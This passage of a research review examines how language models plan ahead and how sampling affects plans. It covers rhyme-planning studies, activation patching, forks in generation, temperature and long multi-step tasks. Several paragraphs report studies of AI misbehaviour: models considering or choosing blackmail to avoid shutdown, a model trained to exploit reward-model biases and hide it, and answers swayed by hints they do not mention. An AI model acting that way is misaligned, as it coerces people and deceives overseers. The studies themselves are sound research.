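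Steering also changed the words in the middle of the line. To test whether these changes helped lead to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model finish each one while they steered it toward the new rhyme. If the changes had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often when finishing the steered line. It did so about equally often for both lines, so the changes had not made the new rhyme more likely.

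When the experimenters stopped steering, the original lines led back to the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time and the steered lines only about 60%. This difference is weaker evidence of preparation than it seems, because they had kept only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully. Under greedy decoding, a model given the same text writes the same last word, so the figure for the original lines was bound to be high.

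The largest models showed some planning over a few words. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model began the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the continuations of 100 children's stories. Larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the target word, such as "had a recurring dream". However, few continuations contained the word, led up to it properly and made sense.

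### Why planning comes late

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning appears only in larger models because it is hard to learn. The model has to represent the planned word and learn how to prepare for it, and the preparation is different for an article, a verb and a line of verse. They found no planning mechanism that served all these tasks. A small model would reduce its loss more by learning other things first, and would then learn planning one task at a time, starting with the common ones.

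Basic training also puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to predict "an", the human text supplies it anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. Suppose planning raises the probability of "an" from 0.5 to 0.9. The loss at that token falls by ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, but it may not fall anywhere else. Bachmann and Nagarajan illustrated this weakness of teacher forcing with paths through a graph.

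If a model writing its own text picks the wrong article, it must either continue with an error such as "a accountant" or switch to another noun. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where the model writes whole answers and developers reward the good ones. They didn't test this. Instruction-trained models were earlier found to plan rhymes and programs better than base models, which fits the idea, but instruction training can also consist of copying good answers instead of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may also encourage a model to write its plan down, which would reduce the need to hold one in the activations.

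### Moving the rhyme to the line break

Ma and Rui tested whether the rhyme moves to a new place before the second line begins. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word the model would write. Later positions can pick up the rhyme through attention, so Ma and Rui compared the probe's accuracy at the line break with its accuracy at the next token.

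The line break had a clear advantage in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. In Gemma 3 it had a clear advantage at every size, which rose from 11 percentage points with 1 billion weights to 38 with 27 billion. The probes found no such signal eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, so the couplets contain something that ordinary text lacks. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the eighth token ahead in ordinary prose is often a word like "the", whereas the last word of a couplet has to match a sound already in the text.

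A probe can't show whether the model uses the information, so Ma and Rui turned to activation patching. They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the rhyme word:

- "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by "and hoped that"
- "She felt a sudden sense of fear," followed by "and hoped that"

They copied the activations at the line break from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, one layer at a time. If the model reads its rhyme from the line break, the second line should now rhyme with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". They did the same with the activations at the rhyme word. For each layer, they used five pairs of prompts and drew 20 samples from each.

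Comparing the effects of changes at different layers shows where the model copies the rhyme from one position to another, because later positions can read a layer's output only in the layers above it. Suppose the model copies the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break at layer 30 and reads it from there afterwards. A change at the rhyme word below layer 30 will alter the rhyme, because the model will copy the change to the line break. Above layer 30, the rhyme has already been copied, so only a change at the line break will alter it.

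Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, follows this pattern. Patching the rhyme word works in the early layers and loses most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. The effect at the line break peaks at 63% in layer 33, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. No other tested model shows this handoff from the rhyme word to the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word works throughout the layers, so these models keep reading the rhyme from the original word while writing the second line.

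Patching all layers at once gives just as clear a contrast. The table gives the share of second lines that take the new rhyme.

| Model | Patching the rhyme word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B responds to both changes because a new rhyme word also changes what the model copies to the line break.

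Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying. Ma and Rui found them by ranking heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word. Patching the top three had almost no effect, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. Patching only what these heads had picked up from the rhyme word changed it in 57%, or about 90% of the peak effect. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. The 90% is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with the random heads is convincing.

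The reason only this model shows the handoff is still unknown. Size can't explain it, since the Llama model is more than twice as large. Gemma treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge them into one, but this difference can't explain the handoff on its own because the smaller Gemma models also keep them separate and show no handoff.

Llama-3.1-70B is a good example of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't rely on. The line break comes right after the rhyme word and may pick up its sound through attention without any later position needing it there. (The patch does leave the real word "fright" in place, so a failed patch shows that the line break can't override that word. The line break might still make a small contribution.)

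Even Gemma-3-27B may store less than a full plan. Ma and Rui counted only whether the last word had the new rhyme sound, so the model may store just that sound at the line break ("rhymes with fear") and not a specific word ("appear"). They also didn't test whether the words before the rhyme led up to it.

### What "universal" covers

These results seem to contradict Maar and colleagues, who found implicit planning in all 23 of their models and called it universal. Most of the disagreement arises because the two groups tested different things.

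| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Delete the first line and the rhyme word, then see whether the rest of the second line suggests the rhyme more often than chance | Yes, in all 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Steer toward a new rhyme, then see whether the steered line suits it better than the original line does | No clear difference in models up to 14 billion weights |
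| Ma and Rui | Change the activations at the line break, then see whether the rhyme changes | Only in Gemma-3-27B |

Maar and colleagues kept whichever steering position worked better, so their steering could have succeeded even if information about the rhyme had not moved to the line break. Ma and Rui interpret those results as showing that most open models leave that information at the rhyme word. When Ma and Rui repeated their own experiment with similar steering vectors, they again found that the information moved to the line break in Gemma-3-27B but not in the other two large models.

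Studies disagree about whether the middle of the line leads up to the rhyme, perhaps partly because their tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed every other clue to the rhyme, so even a weak tendency in the remaining words would show up. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and steered the model toward the new sound, which could hide a small contribution from those words. They also identified sounds through individual features and missed some of them, while Maar and colleagues averaged the activations over many lines.

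All of this is compatible with a weak form of planning. In many open models, the required sound somewhat influences the words before the rhyme, but the model usually gets that sound by attending to the first line again. Claude 3.5 Haiku did more. It had candidate words such as "rabbit" active at the line break and wrote toward one of them. Gemma-3-27B is the only open model known to rely on the line break, and so far only for the sound.

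### Checking whether a word was intended

If a model stores an intention, later positions might be able to use it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests this for a single word. The experimenters showed Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but they filled in its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread" (a technique called prefilling). In the next turn, they asked whether Claude had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude normally replied that it was an accident.

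The model could reach this verdict by rereading the conversation and judging "bread" an unlikely answer, or by comparing "bread" with what it had been about to say, which its activations from before the answer still represent. To tell these apart, the experimenters steered those earlier activations toward "bread" and left all the words unchanged. Claude Opus 4.1 then tended to accept the word as intentional, and even made up a reason for having thought of it. Applying the same steering after the prefilled word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect.

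They repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Opus 4 and 4.1 responded most strongly, and many older Claude models responded to some extent. The most effective layer was slightly past the middle of the network. They conclude that these models use computations cached before the answer, including earlier predictions of what the Assistant would say.

The steering might also have worked by making the sentence seem to be about bread, so that a model judging the answer from scratch would find it reasonable. The experimenters checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly. This shows that it could read the words, but the sentence's apparent topic may still have changed. The paper notes that a model can attend to anything between the raw text and a finished prediction, so there is no sharp line between the two explanations.

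Either way, the result concerns one word from the previous turn, and the experimenters put the relevant information there, as in the other injection experiments. If Ruth's model had represented "she will speak at the dinner" at the word "handbag", it could probably have used that representation when writing the dinner scene. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would form such a representation on its own.

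### Looking for longer plans in Claude

The most extensive recent search for unspoken content in Anthropic's models is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It uses a method called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's activations dispose it to say, either now or later. The researchers calculate how a small change in the activations h at layer l and position t would affect the final layer at that position and every later one. They then average over positions and 1,000 texts:

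J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Applying J(l) to the activations, and then the network's usual output step, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging picks out what the activations would lead the model to say in general, not just in the present text. The researchers can also swap one word for another in the activations and see what changes.

The researchers report one couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night," Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned word also determined the word before it. This is another case of backward planning, in a newer model than Haiku, but it is a single example with no success rate. Because the researchers made the swap at every position,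 the result can't show whether the model stored "fight" at the start of the line or worked it out again at each token.

Another experiment gives more evidence about storage over longer stretches. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and used the lens to see which ones remained active. In lists of unrelated words, the lens could detect only about six of the words read so far at any point. In lists that moved from one category to another, the old category disappeared within a few words of the change. After a run of animals, a single color replaced most of them. Words from the current category stayed active for much longer, so whether a word stayed active depended more on the change of topic than on the number of tokens.

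A plan for the dinner would probably fade in the same way once Ruth spends a page arguing about train times, but attention could still bring it back from "handbag". The researchers found a small group of attention heads that relay this kind of content between positions. Disabling them cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%. This suggests that a model following a plan over several pages retrieves it repeatedly, and that the plan is inactive for much of the time in between.

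The lens can also fail to show a plan. While continuing a passage with fixed line lengths, the model broke its lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no number for the length. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked about the length. The basic lens also lists single tokens without showing how they fit together. Finding "letter", "dinner" and "speak" in Ruth's story would not show whether she intends to speak or fears that someone else will.

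Some of the other findings look like long-term intentions, but in at least one test the model represented an action that its character never took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threatening". The story had made blackmail an option, and the activations represented it, but the unmodified model never attempted it in 180 runs. Similarly, a reader of Ruth's story might think of blackmail when Ruth finds the letter, without expecting her to try it.

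The researchers also examined a model that others had trained to exploit the biases of the reward models used in training and to hide this. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when the question was ordinary arithmetic. Neither word appeared for a comparable model without this training. The trained weights can recreate this lasting disposition in every conversation, so the model doesn't have to carry it from one token to the next. The researchers didn't test whether these words caused the model's behavior.

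Writing down intermediate results makes the model depend less on these unspoken representations. When the researchers suppressed the strongest ones, Claude became much worse at solving school mathematics problems directly, but its performance dropped considerably less when it could write out its steps. A written plan for the dinner could help similarly.

The longest latent plan these studies demonstrate by intervention covers about one line of verse. None of them has found a character's long-range intention stored in the activations and causing an action pages later.

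Ma and Rui's method could be extended to a story. Researchers would write two versions that differ only in one early sentence, which says either that Ruth means to speak or that she means to stay silent. The same thousand tokens would follow in both. Just before the dinner scene, the researchers would swap parts of the cache between the two versions. If swapping only the early sentence's cache reversed what Ruth does, the model would be looking up her intention in that sentence. If swapping only the cache for the next thousand tokens reversed what she does, the model would have carried the intention forward. Judging by the couplets, most open models would probably look it up in the early sentence.

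## Which random draws change the outcome

A model that infers Ruth's intention again at each sentence relies on the story to keep supporting that intention. Each draw adds a token to the story and could change what the model infers later, but most of the thousand draws between the handbag and the dinner almost certainly won't.

### Entropy at a token position

Entropy measures how uncertain a draw is. If token i has probability pᵢ, the entropy at that position is

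H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

When one token is certain, H is zero. In the earlier example where Ruth's letter goes into her handbag, pocket or desk, H is about 0.83 nats at temperature 1, which equals the 1.2 bits given there.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, calculated the entropy of over a million tokens that the open reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote at temperature 1 while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which in a choice between two tokens means the more likely one has a probability of about 99.9%. Another 20% were above 0.672, roughly the entropy of a 60–40 choice. The near-certain tokens mostly complete a word or formula, while the uncertain ones include "wait", "however" and "suppose", which often begin a new step.

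Drawing a near-certain token can't change the outcome much. Let A be the outcome that Ruth speaks at the dinner, and let the drawn token have probability p. Before the draw,

P(A) = p · P(A | this token) + (1 − p) · P(A | another token)

and rearranging gives

P(A | this token) − P(A) = (1 − p) · [P(A | this token) − P(A | another token)]

The term in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so drawing a token with probability p shifts the chance of a disclosure by at most 1 − p. If p is 99.9%, that is at most a tenth of a percentage point. Drawing the unlikely alternative could shift the chance far more, but the program rarely draws it.

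An uncertain draw can also leave the outcome unchanged. "Handbag" and "purse" may be equally likely, and Ruth's plan is the same with either. A fork is a position where different draws lead to different outcomes, not just different wording. Wang and colleagues use the word more loosely, for every token in the most uncertain 20%. By that definition, Ruth's thousand tokens would contain about 200 forks, most of which probably affect only the wording.

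The experiments do show that the uncertain tokens matter more for training. With reinforcement learning applied only to the most uncertain 20% of tokens, Qwen3-8B did about as well as with all tokens, and Qwen3-32B scored 8 and 11 points higher on two years of AIME problems. Training only on the other 80% gave markedly worse results.

### Resampling from every token

To find forks by their effect on the outcome, researchers have to go back to each position and let the model continue from there many times. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

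1. The model writes one answer, and the researchers record the likely alternatives at each position.
2. For every token with a probability of at least 5% at a position, the model writes 30 continuations.
3. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
4. The researchers combine the answers, giving more weight to the likelier tokens. This yields a distribution of final answers for every position, and a statistical model looks for sharp changes in it.

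In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", and nearly all continuations from there ended with the wrong answer. In a school mathematics problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or "by".

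Such changes were common in some tasks and rare in others.

| Task | Questions with at least one sharp change |
|---|---|
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% |
| Writing a short story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| School mathematics | 27% |
| Multiple-choice algebra | 30% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Exam questions from many subjects | 43% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |

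With 30 questions per task, these percentages are rough, and the 7% represents only two stories. The story result is also weak evidence about an open-ended plot like Ruth's, because only one of the two endings made sense. In the letter task, many of the changes happened as the model wrote the answer, so those changes don't reflect an earlier decision.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely an answer was to "survive" sampling, meaning that no sampled token would drastically change the distribution. The average was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. The calculation adds up the risks along one fixed text, but most actual runs soon diverge from it, so a 20% survival rate doesn't mean that four runs in five end with a different answer. The coin task averaged 20% even though its final answer was mostly near certain from the first token.

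*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that forks are sparser than the 2024 graphs implied. The study used two open models with 8 billion weights and 100 exam questions, with 200 continuations per likely token, and 1,000 in a closer look at two questions. Drawing more continuations made the curves smoother, except at a few forks, because most of the jitter had been sampling error. An estimate of a 50% chance is typically off by about 9 percentage points with 30 continuations and by less than 2 with 1,000. Large forks remained, and 21 questions contained a step that moved more than 20 percentage points of probability between answers. But the continuations were at most 400 tokens long for one model and 1,536 for the other, so the study can't show how often forks occur in a long task.

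### Sentences that change the answer

A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, so resampling at every token takes a lot of compute. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences instead. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek's R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At each sentence they drew 100 continuations, then compared the final answers from runs that kept the sentence with those from runs in which the model replaced it with one of a different meaning.

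Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answers most. Calculations made up a third of all sentences but had less effect, because an earlier sentence had usually determined which calculation to do.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by counting five digits of four bits each, which gives 20, and its chance of a correct answer fell over several sentences. In sentence 13 it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. That method gives 19, which is correct because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. If the researchers had forced the model to answer right after sentence 13, they would have missed that sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

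Bogdan and colleagues chose problems the model solved about half the time, so something in the text would decide the answer. Forks are presumably rarer in easy tasks. Where researchers find them also depends on the search method. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) picked branching points by the model's confidence, and the most common tokens there were digits, variables and operators such as "=". On one year of AIME problems, 83% of the points fell inside or just after a key reasoning step.

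Deleting an important sentence may also have little effect if the model writes it again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) counted how many times they had to remove an idea before it stayed away. They gave four open reasoning models a blackmail scenario much like the one Claude Sonnet 4.5 played. Statements about survival disappeared after one to four removals, and their absence hardly changed the decision to blackmail. Plans for what to write to the executive took more removals to eliminate, and their absence had a larger effect. If a plan returns after deletion, the model can infer it again from the rest of the text, so a single unlucky draw is less likely to destroy it.

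### Temperature and success

Lowering the temperature often changes a model's measured success little, even though it makes the model more likely to choose the most likely token at each step. That should help the model keep to its plan, at least where the most likely token is the right one. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on a 100-question multiple-choice exam, with ten attempts per question. None of the models' accuracy changed significantly between temperatures 0 and 1.

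Results for newer models are mixed:

- *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) found no significant difference for Gemini 3 Pro on mental imagery tasks at 0.1, 0.55 and 1. (For the Claude and OpenAI reasoning models it tested, the companies' services required a temperature of 1.)
- In *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, the choices of eleven models did not differ significantly between 0 and the settings their developers recommend.
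- On engineering problems in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), two Gemma 4 models barely changed between 0 and 1. Other models got worse at higher temperatures when they answered without reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b improved when it reasoned first.
- *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a heavily compressed Qwen3-32B, which scored 60.6% with greedy decoding and 65.0% at 0.6, where it got stuck in loops less often.

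None of these tests had an agent work for hours, so they don't show how temperature affects very long plans.

A model's average success rate can stay flat as the temperature changes, even when its success on individual questions changes a lot. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four open models. At temperature zero, a model solves a given question every time or never. As the temperature rises, success falls from 100% on the questions it always solved, while success on the others rises from zero to a peak and then falls. Some of these other questions are easy, in that the model's single most likely answer is wrong but slight randomness is enough for it to answer correctly most of the time.

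High temperatures do break text. In Renze and Guven's test, GPT-3.5 became incoherent above 1, and its accuracy reached zero at about 1.6. The collapse is so abrupt because a vocabulary contains a great many unsuitable tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 99.9%, and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.1% equally. A temperature of T raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. At 1.2, the unsuitable tokens together get about 2%, at 1.5 they get 32%, and at 2 they get 91%. Meanwhile a 60–40 choice between two good tokens only becomes 57–43 at 1.5. So heat does the most damage to the near-certain tokens, which make up half the text. (Excluding unlikely tokens before each draw largely prevents this.)

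Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they set one temperature for the most uncertain 20% of tokens and another for the rest. Moderately raising the temperature for the uncertain tokens improved scores, while raising it for the rest could produce nonsense. Lowering it for the uncertain tokens hurt scores much more than lowering it for the rest, which suggests that some randomness at uncertain points helps a reasoning model find a better approach.

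### Why temperature zero does not secure a plan

Greedy decoding removes the random draw by always choosing the most likely token, but that token isn't always the best one. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows three school mathematics problems in which the most likely token of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct begins a wrong solution. In one, the model writes "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then leaves out the child whose birthday it is. Replacing the comma with "invited", one of the next most likely tokens, leads to the right answer. These are selected examples, but greedy decoding would repeat each mistake on every run.

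Greedy decoding also favors the plan whose next word is more predictable, as it did with "glass" and "handbag", even if that plan is less likely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ruth speaks, but that sentence could begin with any of three words at 20% each. Greedy decoding then picks "Nothing", which has a 40% chance because it always begins the sentence in which Ruth stays silent.

It also remains uncertain which plan the text implies, and a small change in the prompt can reverse the choice. When two tokens are nearly tied, even a rounding error can reverse it, as in Chodavarapu and Xu's test of the cache.

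### Twenty forks in 2,000 tokens

An invented case shows how much the number of forks matters. Suppose a text has 2,000 tokens and 20 forks, and at each fork there is a 5% chance of taking the wrong branch. The model recovers from a wrong branch 80% of the time, and otherwise the plan is lost for good. Each fork then carries a permanent risk of 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%, and the share of runs still on plan at the end is

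0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

If each of the 2,000 tokens had a 1% chance of derailing the plan, only about two runs in a billion (0.99²⁰⁰⁰) would keep to it. But the plan depends on only 20 of those tokens. The wording of the other 1,980 is just as random, but it doesn't affect the plan.

Only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of runs never take a wrong branch, so more than half of the successful runs took at least one and recovered. Unlike in the two-state model of derailment and recovery, a run that goes astray here cannot always recover later.

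The same case helps explain why temperature has so little effect on average. Suppose that at a few of the 20 forks the model gives the wrong branch a probability of 60%, and the chance of recovery is still 80%.

| Forks where the model favors the wrong branch | On plan at temperature 1 | On plan at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 80% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 57% | 51% |

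Greedy decoding avoids unlucky draws, but it makes the wrong choice wherever the model gives a wrong token the highest probability. At temperature 0, a given story either recovers on every run or never does, so the figures for that setting are averages over many different stories.

### A character with a secret

If forks were equally common here, Ruth's thousand tokens would contain ten, as in the earlier example where 90% of stories survived. One fork might come when the nephew asks whether she has seen the will, and the next word is "yes" or "no". Another might come when she passes the fireplace with the letter in her hand. Whether she smiles or nods at the vicar probably makes no difference.

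Recovery is harder for a character with a secret, because she can't take back what she has told someone. If two of the ten forks each carry a 5% chance that she tells the nephew, the share of runs that stay on plan falls to 0.95² × 0.99⁸, or about 83%.

A hint that the model doesn't mention can also affect its answer without any single sentence being decisive. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and picked 40 cases in which it gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first few sentences of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, had the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with more and more sentences. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence.

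The letter in the handbag could have the same effect on Ruth's conversation with the nephew. Each evasive reply would make the next one a little more likely, and he might suspect her by the time they sit down to dinner. Resampling any one reply, though, would have changed little.

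## How many steps a model can carry out

Ruth's disclosure can fail because the model loses her plan or because it carries the plan out badly, and most tests of long tasks can't distinguish the two. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested execution alone by giving models both the plan and all the knowledge they needed.

The task was to keep a running total. The model first receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, it receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to its total. If "doubt" is −64 and "alone" is 46, the total is −64 after the first word and −18 after the second. The words are the plan because they specify what to look up next, and each word is one step.

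### From one step to many

The horizon length here is the number of steps at which the share of runs without any mistake falls below a chosen level s, usually 50%. Under LeCun's assumptions of a constant accuracy p, independent errors and no recovery, the chance of completing H steps is pᴴ, and setting this equal to s gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
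|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

The 50% column is LeCun's half-life measured in steps instead of tokens, but Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that small improvements in accuracy matter a lot. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, even though the gain looks trivial on a test with one step per question. They adopt the formula's assumptions only for this illustration, because their own experiments contradict one of them.

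### The running total

One study tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, giving them one word per turn and no chance to reason before answering. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result. The model started well above that level, so its accuracy must have fallen as the turns went on.

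Sinha and colleagues measured how a model's accuracy at each step changes over a run. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, so one mistake didn't make every later turn wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell as the runs went on. The larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although most of the smaller ones could do a single step just as well.

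The models were nearly perfect at looking up words alone or adding two numbers alone. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, accuracy fell slowly. The main difficulty was keeping the total while also looking up words.

Random sampling explains little of this. The main runs used temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7, and repeating them at temperature 0 gave the same trends. At temperature 0, the wrong totals were the ones the models assigned the highest probability.

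### Mistakes already in the context

Accuracy could fall because the context gets longer, or because of self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors after seeing its own earlier errors. In ordinary runs both happen together, since a longer conversation also contains more mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

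When all the earlier answers were correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. The smaller models did lose accuracy this way, but models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained nearly perfect. When the researchers put errors into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell in both large and small models, and more errors made it fall further.

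Making a model larger doesn't eliminate self-conditioning, probably because larger models are better at working out from the context what kind of text they are continuing. A hundred totals with frequent mistakes suggest a careless bookkeeper, so the most likely continuation contains another mistake. The model makes the same inference when it writes Ruth as braver after a few brave sentences.

Something similar seems to happen in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are subjective, and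 an agent can also get stuck because the task is too hard for it.

### Reasoning before each answer

The Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, which turns them into reasoning models. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may benefit because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so they approach each turn afresh. The Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when the researchers prompted them to reason step by step and gave them a history with reasoning in it. But the Gemma 3 models differed from the thinking models in both training and what remained in the context, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two matters.

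A further experiment shows that the context affects how long a model can continue, at least somewhat. When the software kept only the most recent turns, a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights could continue for longer without new training. Asking models to check their earlier totals worked less well. Gemma improved at first, but then the long checks filled its context. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

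Reasoning also increases how much a model can do in one turn. In another test, the model received many words at once and had to report only the final total. Its score was the largest number of words, or steps, it could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, and none of the large models tested got beyond six. DeepSeek-R1, its thinking counterpart, passed 100. Among the other thinking models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If every step were equally reliable, Claude 4 Sonnet would make one error in about 1,900 steps and GPT-5 one in about 9,800.

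In principle, a Transformer could add a list of numbers in parallel, so a future model might pass this test without writing anything down. The researchers therefore repeated it with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is harder to do in parallel. Even the largest models couldn't multiply two matrices without writing out their reasoning, but they could multiply many more when they did. A network's depth limits how many sequential steps it can carry out for each token, and writing down intermediate results gets around that limit.

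### Voting on a million moves

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, chose the Towers of Hanoi puzzle as a task that a single mistake would ruin. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of finishing. In earlier tests, reasoning models became unreliable beyond five or six disks.

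Their system, MAKER, calls a model separately for every move.

1. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model writes the next move and the position that results from it.
3. A program discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both are often signs that the model has become confused.
4. The program draws more answers until one of them leads every other by k votes. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

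Let p be the chance that one answer is correct, and suppose there is only one wrong alternative. The correct answer then wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 99.9%, a required lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks need few extra votes per move. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a thinking mode, and it completed the puzzle without an error. Most moves needed a few answers, though one took 18 rounds.

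Random sampling helps here because a rare mistake in one sample is unlikely to recur in the next few. Dividing the work into separate calls matters just as much, because in each call the model reads a short prompt with no record of past mistakes to self-condition on.

The method requires someone to supply the strategy and divide the work into steps so small that the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one. A short description of the current state must contain everything the next step needs, and the program must be able to tell whether two answers agree. Errors also have to vary between draws, since voting can't remove a mistake that the model makes almost every time. Ruth's story meets few of these conditions. Two good versions of her next sentence will rarely match word for word, and no one-page list of facts captures everything that makes the dinner scene work. A program could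 still use voting to answer simple questions about the story, such as where the letter is.

In their own task, Sinha and colleagues had the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 model answer each turn several times without reasoning, and took the most common answer. This voting used about as many tokens in total as a chain of thought, but it did only slightly better than a single answer and much worse than reasoning.

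The two results are compatible. With two words per turn, Gemma rarely got the total right without reasoning, and voting makes the most common answer more likely to win. If the correct answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong one has 60%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct result to 23%. With one word per turn, the individual answers were good, but they all came from the same long history, including its earlier mistakes, so voting probably removed only the errors that differed between samples.

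### Tasks measured in human hours

Looking up words and moving disks are very uniform tasks. The research organization METR uses more varied ones, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures their length by how long skilled people take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent, meaning a model together with software that gives it tools, usually attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the success rate on this curve is one half.

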